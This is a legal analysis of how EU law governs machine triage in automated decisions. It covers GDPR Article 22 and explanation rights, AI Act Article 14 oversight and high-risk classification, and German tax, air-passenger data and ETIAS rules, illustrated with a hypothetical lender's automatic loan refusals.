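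The ICO notes that frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. If officers reverse 50 of the 150 refusals that applicants contest, the lender should also look at the applicants who never complained.

The process can be too slow to help, for example when a homebuyer loses a house while waiting for a response. The organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within one month, but it can take a further two months if the request is complex.

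The safeguards also work poorly when a system reorders a queue. An applicant who is refused a loan receives a letter, but one whose application is moved to the back of the queue may notice only that she hasn't had an answer. If her place in the queue significantly affects her, the lender should tell her about it and about her right to challenge it. Otherwise she will have no reason to ask for a person to review it.

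### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on explanations

A person cannot usefully contest a score she doesn't understand. The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, resisted giving her a fuller explanation, citing its trade secrets.

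CK invoked Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. It might be enough to show how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

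The Court linked this right to the safeguards in Article 22, because a person needs to understand a decision before she can express a view on it or contest it. It also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

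Machine triage complicates the kind of explanation the Court had in mind. Suppose an applicant scored 0.37 and would have scored 0.45 without one missed payment, which she disputes. The higher score would not have secured her the loan, but it would have put her file in the uncertain band, where an officer would have read it. A useful explanation would tell her that the disputed payment also kept her from getting a human review. The judgment did not concern such thresholds, but they are part of the procedure the lender applied to her.

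In the UK, the ICO's draft has a similar effect. It requires a concise explanation of the reasons for the individual decision and recommends systems that record the key decision points.

### Why individual rights may not be enough

Lazcoz and de Hert doubt that a right to human intervention can do much to control automated systems. An earlier version of the right, in a 1995 directive, was rarely enforced and easy to circumvent, and they feared the same was happening to Article 22. They also point out that people learn little about the quality of the review through this right. A reviewer may defer to the machine, and the person affected has no separate right to learn who was involved or what the reviewer did.

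This pessimism dates from 2022 and is now partly out of date. Drivers have since won against Uber and Ola in Amsterdam, and the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings have made Article 22 and the right to an explanation much more useful in court. But these cases took years, and the people who brought them were unusually persistent, several of them with organised support.

Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed that their tools only supported human decisions. An employer that believes this has no reason to tell rejected candidates that software decided their cases or that they can ask for a human review. The right to ask for one is therefore least likely to help people whose cases were reviewed only as a formality, because the organisation already counts that review as a human decision.

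Lazcoz and de Hert propose treating human intervention as part of an organisation's duty to show that it complies with the GDPR. The main tool would be the *data protection impact assessment*, a study of risks that organisations must carry out before high-risk uses of personal data. The lender would have to explain who reviews what before introducing its system, and afterwards produce evidence that the reviews work. This would protect applicants who never complain, but it would also leave much of the first judgment to the lender, and Lazcoz and de Hert accept that impact assessments have limitations. Assessments and complaints work better together, since successful complaints are evidence that an organisation's favourable assessment of itself may be wrong.

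### The Digital Omnibus and the future of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract gateway in the data-protection half of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties. The proposal would have changed Article 22 from prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them under certain conditions. An automated decision could also have counted as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The lender would then not have to worry that its officers' 1,500 reviews undermined its case for automating the rest.

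EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a paper by a network of European digital-rights groups, argues that this would make the test circular. A company could design its service around automation and then cite that design as proof that automation was necessary. The lender, for instance, could dismiss most of its officers and then argue that it had nobody left to read the files. This is a serious objection, though the present test already gives some advantage to firms without reviewers. A better amendment would base the test on whether human review was practicable for a firm of that size, regardless of the staff it had chosen to keep.

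The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position more than once. Their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the amendment and left Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. The second draft restored part of the idea. The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition but clarifies in a recital what contractual necessity means.

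The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, contains the wording of that recital. Under it, the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". Where several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. The draft thus compares automated methods with each other and largely drops the comparison with a loan officer. A recital has less force than an article, but a court would probably give this one considerable weight, and the refused applicant's argument that an officer could have read her file would be much weaker.

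The same draft could make explanations harder to obtain, because it would let an organisation refuse an access request if it can demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to claim compensation. CK used the right of access to obtain her ruling. An honest applicant should still succeed, but she might first have to defend her motives.

Governments had planned to agree on a position in June 2026. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other member states asked for more time. The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 21 October. White's summary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The May draft shows the direction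 the Council was taking on automated decisions, though its wording may have changed before October.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The political camps were still far apart in early October (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Cornelißen expects Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), after which Parliament must negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission. Until a new law applies, an EU lender has to justify its automatic refusals under the present Article 22.

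## What "effective" human oversight means in the EU AI Act

From December 2027, an EU lender that has found a legal ground for its automatic refusals will also have to satisfy the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The article doesn't mention triage or state whether a person must look at each case, which matters a great deal to a lender whose system closes 8,500 of 10,000 files on its own.

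### Which sorting systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and several of them involve sorting people:

- evaluating people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score;
- recruiting people, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates;
- assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services;
- classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

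The list is exhaustive and does not include choosing ordinary tax returns for audit, so a tax office may be able to let software pick its cases without any duty under Article 14.

The most detailed official explanation of the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July, according to its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, but had not adopted a final version by early December. The guidelines will not be binding even once adopted.

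Under the draft, a system's risk class depends on the provider's intended purpose. Human review does not change that purpose, so a software company cannot make a credit-scoring tool low-risk by writing in the manual that an officer must confirm every result. If a lender uses the tool's scores only to reorder the queue and its officers read every file, it makes no solely automated refusals under the GDPR, but the system is still high-risk.

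According to the European Commission, if a provider's sales material presents a tool as suitable for lending, the provider cannot keep the tool outside the Act's list of high-risk uses by excluding lending in the terms of service. An organisation can also become a provider unintentionally. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs may change the chatbot's intended purpose and so take on the provider's duties.

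The lender's model would not be high-risk if it scored only companies, or only people applying for holiday loans, which the Commission doesn't regard as essential. A model that scores applicants for both holiday loans and mortgages is high-risk.

### The exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or carries out a preparatory task. The rationale is that such systems do not materially influence the outcome.

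The European Commission reads the exception for preparatory tasks narrowly, so arguing that sorting merely prepares a decision may not be enough to qualify. Indexing, searching and translating files are preparatory because they organise material for an assessment without making one. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is not preparatory, even if an official decides afterwards. The lender's score is an evaluation, so the exception doesn't cover it.

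The exception for narrow procedural tasks covers some sorting. Software may sort school applications by the grade applied for and send incomplete forms back to applicants. The exception no longer applies once the software attaches a score or rank to the material or marks documents as "useful" or "less useful". In a visa office, for example, the exception allows a program to file passports and itineraries in fixed folders, but not to hide documents from the official or rank them in a way that evaluates them.

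The exception for detecting patterns does cover one kind of machine triage. A lender could use software to compare its officers' decisions with past patterns and flag unusual ones for a senior colleague. The exception applies if the officer has already completed the assessment and the colleague properly reviews the case before changing anything. The software then chooses which cases get a second human review, after an officer has assessed every case.

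Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four exceptions. The lender's model is therefore high-risk however small a part it plays. The software that checks the officers' decisions is also high-risk if it evaluates the officers' personal characteristics. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that systems used in recruitment and credit assessment usually profile people in some way. Few providers of triage software for those fields will therefore be able to use the exceptions.

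Not all classification is profiling. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody uses the groups to draw conclusions about them. Customs software that scores containers for risk evaluates goods rather than people.

A provider might split its product into one module that scores applicants and another that only sorts numbers. The Commission would assess the two together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules.

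### Ranking, flagging and prioritising in the Commission's draft

The draft contains many examples of sorting. Those closest to machine triage come out as follows.

| What the system does | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks job applicants; recruiters may override it | High-risk | Recruiters use the ranking as a main input |
| Labels job applicants "high risk" after background checks | High-risk | It profiles them and affects who advances |
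| Puts claims for unemployment support in order of priority | High-risk | The order affects when people get support |
| Flags benefit claims for a fraud check by an official | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Selects healthcare applications for in-depth examination | High-risk | The selection is a decisive step towards access |
| Alerts a call-taker that a waiting emergency call is life-threatening | High-risk | It classifies emergency calls |
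| Names the official or body that should assess a benefit claim | Outside the listed use | It does not evaluate eligibility |
| Detects fraud in credit applications | Outside the listed use | The Act exempts it |

The background-check example comes closest to a case that nobody reviews. The Commission notes that an employer with many applicants may use the labels as a filter, so that some applicants are "excluded before a caseworker reviews their file". It mentions that human review is formally part of the process but gives this no weight.

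These examples require less influence than the determining role required in SCHUFA. The Commission considers recruitment software high-risk if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by giving some candidates priority. A ranking that employers treat as one factor among several could therefore have too little influence to count as a decision under the GDPR but still make the software high-risk.

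The distinction between ranking claims and assigning them to officials is harder to apply than it looks in the table. It works if software reads a claim for sickness benefit and sends it to the sickness team. But if the same software sends some claims to an experienced official and others to automatic approval, no official reviews the second group, and choosing which claims go there requires some view of the claimant's eligibility. By the Commission's reasoning, this system should be high-risk.

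The treatment of fraud is less satisfactory. Software that flags benefit claimants as possible fraudsters is high-risk, but software that flags loan applicants is not if its main purpose is to detect fraud, even though either person may wait weeks for money. The difference comes from the wording of the Act, so the Commission could not have removed it in guidelines. The GDPR still applies to both kinds of software.

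In emergency departments, a system that sets the order of patients without making a clinical assessment is high-risk under Annex III, but triage software that counts as a medical device may come under the rules for regulated products instead. Software that only schedules medical appointments falls outside the use listed in Annex III.

The Commission explains that systems which financial institutions put into service before the high-risk rules apply are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether moving a threshold would be such a change. Raising the lower threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 doesn't change the model, but it removes human review for everyone who scores between the two. If "design" includes how the system divides work between software and staff, that is a significant change.

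### The five abilities in Article 14

The Commission has not yet issued guidelines explaining Article 14, but it plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Under the article, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

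Paragraph 4 lists five things the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. Suppose the lender gives this job to a supervisor who does not normally read applications.

| Ability | What the supervisor might do | Whether she needs individual files |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Compare each day's refusal rate with the expected rate | No |
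| Remain aware of automation bias | Question a result that looks plausible | Only when she assesses particular results |
| Interpret the output correctly | Find out which factors produced a score of 0.37 | Some of them |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation" | Reopen a refusal | Yes, any file she might need to change |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt all automatic refusals | No |

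She can do most of this from a screen of statistics. Overriding a particular output is harder, because she cannot override a refusal that she does not know about.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* questions whether the Act should address the bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it. The criticism is fair, given the experiments in which experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Awareness helps even less in cases that no one reviews.

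### Whether a person must see every case

The wording considerably supports overseeing the system as a whole. Overseers must be "enabled" to override outputs, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". This gives them a power without requiring them to use it on every file. Paragraph 3 also adjusts oversight to the system's "level of autonomy", a phrase that would have little purpose if every system had to wait for a person's approval.

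The clause on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that inform decisions taken by people, so the drafters evidently expected some high-risk systems to take decisions themselves. One example in the Commission's draft is a system that checks an application for social benefits against external databases and then generates a decision on eligibility. The draft classifies this system as high-risk, and it states elsewhere that the classification does not prohibit a system's use.

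Paragraph 5 provides the best argument, because it shows that the legislature knew how to require human checks case by case but did so only there. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work where two checks would be disproportionate.

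The simpler reading of paragraph 5 is that it requires a two-person check for biometric identification that other high-risk systems do not need. A critic can answer that paragraph 5 applies "in addition" to the other measures, so one person must already check each output of any high-risk system, and biometric identification needs a second person. But paragraph 3 does not mention a check by one person, so the critic has to infer the general rule from an exception to it.

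Even this rule, the strictest oversight rule in Article 14, allows machine triage, provided that people check the results that lead to action. If a system lawfully compares 50,000 faces with a list of wanted people and reports 20 matches, two people must verify each match, but nobody has to look at the other 49,980 faces. The rule protects people whom the system wrongly identifies, but does nothing to find a wanted person whom it missed.

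The counterargument rests on the phrase "in any particular situation" and the requirement that oversight be effective. If the lender's 2,500 refusals go out as soon as the system produces them, the supervisor has no real power to override them. A stop button doesn't solve this, because she would press it after noticing that something was wrong with the system, and most of the 500 or so mistaken refusals come from a system that is working normally.

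The supervisor also needs enough time. If the 2,500 refusals arrive over a month and she has 150 working hours, she could spend 3.6 minutes on each one, provided she did nothing else. She would have time to review only a few properly, even if the lender could point to her access to every file.

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, comes closest to requiring that a person be involved in each case. Its guide to Article 14 distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a person intervenes in every action, from "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person can reverse the system's actions afterwards. AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases. It is reluctant to recommend human-on-the-loop oversight because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

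The guide illustrates this with two invented systems. An insulin pump proposes a dose, which a doctor must confirm or adjust before the patient receives it. A second system proposes amounts of aid for families, and an official reviews each one. Under the same approach, an officer would have to read all 10,000 of the lender's applications.

AESIA's recommendation goes further than the Act. Its guide is not legally binding, and AESIA acknowledges that intervening in every action is often impossible because there are too many. AESIA wrote the guide as practical help until European standards arrive, and plans to update it. But its reason for preferring prior review is useful for deciding what oversight is proportionate. Prior review matters more for a dose of insulin, which a doctor cannot take back, than for a mistaken loan refusal, which a lender can correct a day later with little harm to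 most applicants.

Article 14 is best read as requiring that a person be able to review any case while a change would still help, but not that a person see every case. This reading gives the phrase "in any particular situation" some practical meaning without creating a general duty of prior review. No court has ruled on the point yet, and the Commission may take a different view in its next guidelines.

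### Sampling, alerts and the power to recall cases

On this reading, the lender has to give its supervisor some way of finding the files that need her attention. The simplest way is a random sample. Suppose a fault deletes the salaries of one bank's customers from the data, and the system wrongly refuses 100 of them. If staff check a random 5% of the 2,500 refusals, they will read 125 files and find about five of the 100. Five applicants who use the same bank and have no recorded income should arouse suspicion, though staff who each read only a few of the files might not notice the connection.

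The sample alone would leave about 95 people refused. To help them, the lender must also be able to recall cases. It must keep records that staff can use to find the bank's other customers, and let the supervisor reopen those files and withdraw the refusals. If the lender holds its refusal letters for 24 hours, the supervisor may be able to correct some cases before the applicants hear anything.

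Alerts draw attention to problems faster than sampling does. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, explains that a system should guide people on when and how to intervene. People who examined every output would not need such guidance. The lender could set an alert for any day when refusals rise from the usual 25% to above 35%, or for any file with missing data.

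Alerts on individual files share a weakness with the lender's thresholds, because a machine still decides which cases people see. If a model wrongly scores an applicant at 0.10 because of an outdated debt record, nothing prompts it to raise an alert. Random sampling is slower but does not depend on the system detecting its own mistake, so each method covers some of the other's failures.

None of this transfers easily to emergencies. If software ranks a stroke patient as non-urgent, a sample drawn at the end of the shift or a recall comes too late. Effective oversight there probably requires a trained person to look at each low-ranked patient soon after arrival. Article 14 can therefore require human review of every patient in an emergency department but of far fewer cases in a loan office.

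### The deployer's part under Article 26

Good design does not help if the lender assigns oversight to someone who has no time for it. According to VDE's summary of Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to suitable people, follow the provider's instructions for use, take care that the input data are relevant and representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

A deployer's duty under Article 26 to follow the provider's instructions could determine whether a person must see each case. Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions require an officer to read every proposed refusal, a lender that sends refusals without that review breaches Article 26, even if Article 14 would have allowed the provider to design the system differently. Two lenders with identical thresholds could therefore have different duties because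 they bought their models from different companies.

Providers have an incentive to abuse this. A software company could advertise savings on staff, then write in the manual that a qualified person must check every result, and leave its customers to take the blame. Article 14 makes that strategy risky because oversight must also address "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a provider can easily foresee that a customer who bought the system to avoid reading files will not read them. The provider should at least design the system to show when reviews are not taking place.

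AESIA's guide gives the deployer more of the choice. The deployer determines how much autonomy the system has, and the provider supplies the technical means for each level. This fits a lender that buys flexible software and sets its own thresholds. The lender still has to stay within the provider's instructions, so it should get the permitted arrangements in writing before it buys.

### Testing whether oversight works

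An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and that the supervisor attended a course, but it is much harder to establish whether the supervisor would notice a problem. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce wrong results so that the organisation can see how its staff respond. For example, the system might show a doctor an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to spot and correct the mistake.

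AESIA would restrict this mode to test environments, because planting errors in live use could cause real errors. The EDPS checklist, however, draws on the airport practice of inserting fictional weapons into live scans. Testing away from live cases is safer for patients and applicants, but staff who know they are in a test will probably pay more attention than usual, so the results may overstate how well they normally catch errors.

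AESIA's examples also test only people who are shown a proposed result. With machine triage, errors that never reach a reviewer are more worrying. A suitable test for the lender would feed 100 strong applications into a copy of its system, make the system refuse them all, and record how long the supervisor takes to notice. If the dashboard shows nothing unusual after a week, the lender has good reason to doubt that its oversight is effective, however well its officers perform on the files they receive.

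### The standard that is meant to fill in the details

A technical standard will eventually give providers an easier way to show they comply. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the Act at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirement the standard covers.

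Readers looking for the standard on human oversight may open the wrong document. AESIA and VDE both refer to EN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. But the draft of part 1 issued in May, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has only "Logging" as its part title. Human oversight has moved to part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for that draft, gives 7 August as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

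VDE reported in February, before the standard was split into parts, that it would cover risk management, technical design, measures for deployers, biometric identification and the instructions for use. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary of part 3, describes requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector and are mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. Such a document can require a provider to make overriding possible, but it is unlikely to specify how many refusals a lender's officer should read.

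The draft may be published soon after its enquiry ends. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if its enquiry has a positive outcome, and leave the comments for the next version. If they do so here, objections about unreviewed cases will not change the first edition. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. Providers cannot yet rely on a standard to prove that their human oversight is effective.

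### How a system can satisfy Article 14 and breach Article 22

Suppose the lender does everything Article 14 could reasonably require for loan applications. Its supervisor understands the model, receives alerts, can stop the system, and can open any refusal in the 24 hours before the letter goes out. In one month she opens 60 of the 2,500 refusals and reverses 12. She oversees the whole system and uses her powers sensibly.

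Under the per-person reading of Article 22, the other 2,440 refusals are still solely automated decisions. A supervisor had the chance to open those files and correct the machine, but did not take part in the decisions as an officer who weighs a file does. Unless one of the three gateways applies, the refusals are unlawful, however good the lender's dashboard is.

| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
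|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether people can oversee and correct the system | Whether a person took a real part in the decision |
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| Who must comply | The provider, with related duties for the deployer | The organisation responsible for the decision |
| Reversing a decision later | Counts as oversight | Does not make the original decision a human one |
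| What a refused applicant can demand | No human review | Human intervention, if the organisation relies on contract or consent |

The lender cannot rely on the AI Act as the law that authorises its refusals. The Commission's draft states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful, and that the Act leaves data protection law unaffected. Article 14 does not permit any particular decision about anyone, so it cannot satisfy the exception for decisions authorised by law, though a national statute on automated lending might.

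Conversely, the software company can breach Article 14 even when none of the lending decisions is solely automated. Another lender's officers might read all 10,000 files, gather further information and depart from the score whenever they disagree with it. The company would still be in breach if it never explained the model's limits and gave the officers no way to interrupt it.

Article 22 also covers some software that the AI Act does not. The ombudsman in Finland considered that Article 22 applied to the credit company that used an age threshold to exclude applicants. A program that only compares a date of birth with a fixed limit infers nothing, so it is probably not an AI system under the Act, in which case no provider has to design it for oversight.

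The lender's compliance with Article 14 may help an applicant win against it under Article 22. AESIA advises that a system should record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. The lender needs these records to recall cases and to show that its supervisor is active. If one of the 2,440 applicants disputed the decision on her application, the same records would be evidence that nobody opened her file.

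## Laws that let a machine choose which cases officials check

The AI Act does not authorise decisions about anyone, so an organisation that wants to close cases without human review needs authority from elsewhere. Legislatures have given some public bodies that authority. German tax law and the EU's rules on air-passenger data and on its planned travel permit, ETIAS, all explicitly provide for machine triage. Their conditions differ considerably, partly because people may want an official to look at their tax refund but not at their travel plans.

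### German tax returns

Since the Taxation Modernization Act came into force on 1 January 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue an employee a binding tax assessment without any official reading the return. The offices have a duty to investigate the facts, and *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform, presents risk software as the way to meet it. Officials no longer need to read every return, but the software has to find the ones that need a closer look.

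Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess tax fully automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the case personally. LawEuro's *I. General provisions. 1st Subchapter. Tax assessment. Assessment and determination procedures* reproduces the section in English. The software works from the return and information the office already holds, and the decision is complete when the processing ends. Article 22 of the GDPR requires an express rule of this kind for decisions authorised by law.

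Most of the safeguards are in section 88(5), which appears in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*. Tax offices may use risk software to judge which returns need further investigation, and should take cost-effectiveness into account. The section sets four minimum conditions:

- officials must comprehensively review a "sufficient number" of cases chosen at random;
- officials must review the cases that the software picks out;
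- officials must be able to select other cases themselves;
- regular reviews must establish whether the software is meeting its objectives.

The random sample can catch problems the software was not designed to detect. If thousands of people start claiming deductions for home offices that do not exist, and no risk rule covers home offices, their returns will pass. An official who reviews a random return in full may ask to see the office. The sample can also help taxpayers. Section 88(1) requires tax offices to consider circumstances in the taxpayer's favour, but software designed to find evasion is unlikely to flag a widow who forgot to claim a deduction.

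The power to select cases lets officials use local knowledge. An official may read in the newspaper that a factory closed in March and wonder why its former workers claimed a full year of commuting. The software may classify each of their returns as ordinary, but she can select them all. The power does little for a taxpayer whose case no official has a reason to consider.

An automated assessment is also not always final. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a note from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that tax offices may examine a case at any time within the limitation period. They can issue an assessment "with a review proviso", which leaves the case open for a later audit, and usually do so for entrepreneurs and companies. While the proviso lasts, the office can change the assessment and the taxpayer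 can request a change.

### The free-text field

German taxpayers can also take their own returns out of the automated process. Section 150(7) requires any return that could lead to a fully automated assessment to include a section or data field where taxpayers can give information they think an official should consider, such as "I moved house twice for work and am not sure which costs count." Under section 155(4), using this field is cause for an official to handle the case.

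This happens before the decision, whereas the GDPR's right to human intervention helps people only afterwards. The taxpayer also doesn't need to know how the software works or show that it made a mistake.

Reviewing what taxpayers write in the field takes up some of the time that automation saves. Suppose the software would otherwise clear 60,000 returns in one office, and 3% of those taxpayers write something in the field. Officials then have 1,800 extra cases to review, three times as many as in a 1% random sample. Some entries will be trivial, but they at least show officials what worries the taxpayers, which they would not learn from a random sample.

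Employers, pension funds and health insurers send data directly to the tax office, and section 150(7) treats those data as the taxpayer's own statement unless she contradicts them in the field provided. The office should normally hear a taxpayer before it departs significantly from her return to her disadvantage. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, it should skip the hearing when it uses these third-party data instead of her figures. If an employer mistakenly reports €54,000 in wages instead of €45,000, the taxpayer may first learn of the error from her tax bill. The bill must explain how to challenge it and by when, so she can still get the figure corrected if she notices the error.

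Taxpayers cannot find out how the software chooses cases, because Section 88(5) forbids publishing the details if doing so could jeopardise the consistency and lawfulness of taxation. The restriction is reasonable, since a taxpayer who knew that the software ignored donations below €300 could invent one of €299. That reasoning hardly applies to the random sample, because nobody can arrange a return to avoid random selection. Publishing the sample's size and the error rate it revealed would let outsiders judge whether the number of reviews was "sufficient".

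### Air passengers: a person reviews every hit

Airlines flying between an EU country and a country outside the EU send booking data to the EU country's *passenger information unit*, and in some cases they also do so for flights within the EU. These *passenger name records* (PNR) include itineraries, contact details and means of payment. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, the unit's software compares them with databases and with criteria set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the Directive into effect, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states that the Directive's powers must be limited to what is strictly necessary.

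The Court of Justice (CJEU) described a two-stage process. The software first reports a "hit", and a member of the unit then reviews it individually "by non-automated means". The unit may send the passenger's data to the police or another competent authority only after this review. The authority may not take a decision that significantly affects the passenger solely because of the automated result. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the authority must give preference to the reviewer.

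The software's record explains this caution. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people it flagged were wrong matches. The Court accepted that the system could still help to fight crime, but held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

It therefore set detailed requirements for that check. Member states must give reviewers clear rules, including objective criteria for judging whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes covered. Reviewers must also look for discriminatory results. If the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the data on. The unit must document both the automated processing and the reviews, which is the kind of proof Uber lacked in Amsterdam.

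The software's criteria must take account of facts that point away from guilt as well as towards it. The unit must review the criteria regularly and learn from false hits to reduce their number. The criteria must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, on the basis of characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

### The ban on self-learning criteria

The CJEU concluded that the Directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Such a system might also make human review pointless, because if nobody can understand why it flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger has little to challenge in court.

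It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that learned from past data but no longer changes, such as the lender's credit model. If a unit trained such a model, examined its weights and then fixed them, people would have reviewed the criteria before use, and the Court's first reason would not apply. The second reason would still apply if the model were too complex for a reviewer to explain a particular hit. A short list of fixed weights should therefore be acceptable under both reasons, but a large neural network would probably fail under the second even if nobody ever updated it.

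A passenger may not be entitled to see the criteria while the authorities are dealing with her case, but she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The court and, unless state security is at stake, the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. German tax law is stricter about keeping the details of its risk software secret, although a wrong tax bill is usually easier to contest than a wrong suspicion.

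### Passengers the software does not flag

The judgment has no equivalent of the German random sample. To examine the records of someone whom the first assessment cleared, the police need new circumstances that justify it. A court or an independent authority must also approve the request beforehand, except in urgent cases. Officials therefore cannot pull a passenger's record on a hunch, as they could with any tax return.

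This is defensible, since randomly checking cleared passengers would mean looking into the travel of people nobody has reason to suspect. The drawback is that reviewing every hit shows the units how many innocent people the software flags, but not how many dangerous people it misses. The Court acknowledged both kinds of error but had figures only for the first. Each unit's data protection officer can access all the data the unit processes, but her task is to monitor whether the processing is lawful, not to look for missed suspects.

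### ETIAS: a machine may approve but not refuse

ETIAS would apply machine triage to travellers' applications for authorisation. Under Regulation 2018/1240, an applicant fills in an online form, and the system compares her answers with EU and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If there is no hit, it issues the authorisation automatically. Politis' *ETIAS Delayed Again With No New Launch Date* reports that most applications should take only minutes.

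After a hit, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, first check whether the data match the applicant. A traveller who merely shares a name with a wanted person should get her authorisation at this point. If the match is genuine or doubts remain, a national unit processes the application manually. If the hit came from a risk indicator, the unit's officials must assess the risk individually and may not refuse the applicant automatically because of the hit. A refused applicant can appeal.

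The division of work is the same as at the cautious lender. An automatic approval is less final here than a loan, because border guards can still refuse entry to a traveller who holds a valid authorisation. The Central Unit must also regularly audit how applications are handled and how the risk indicators are used, though the regulation doesn't require a random sample of approvals.

ETIAS is not yet operating, so nobody knows how many applications it would pass to officials, or how often those officials would depart from its suggestions. In August 2026, Euronews reported in *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) that the EU had postponed the system indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers at the EU's borders. By 17 October there was no launch date, and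 Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a start in 2026 unlikely.

| | German tax returns | Air-passenger data | ETIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software finds nothing | Automatic tax assessment | The unit passes nothing to the police | Automatic authorisation |
| Software flags the case | An official reviews the return | A person reviews the hit before the unit passes on any data | Staff verify the match; only officials can refuse |
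| Later check on unflagged cases | Random sample; officials may select cases | Only with new circumstances and, normally, prior approval | Regular audits; border guards may still refuse entry |
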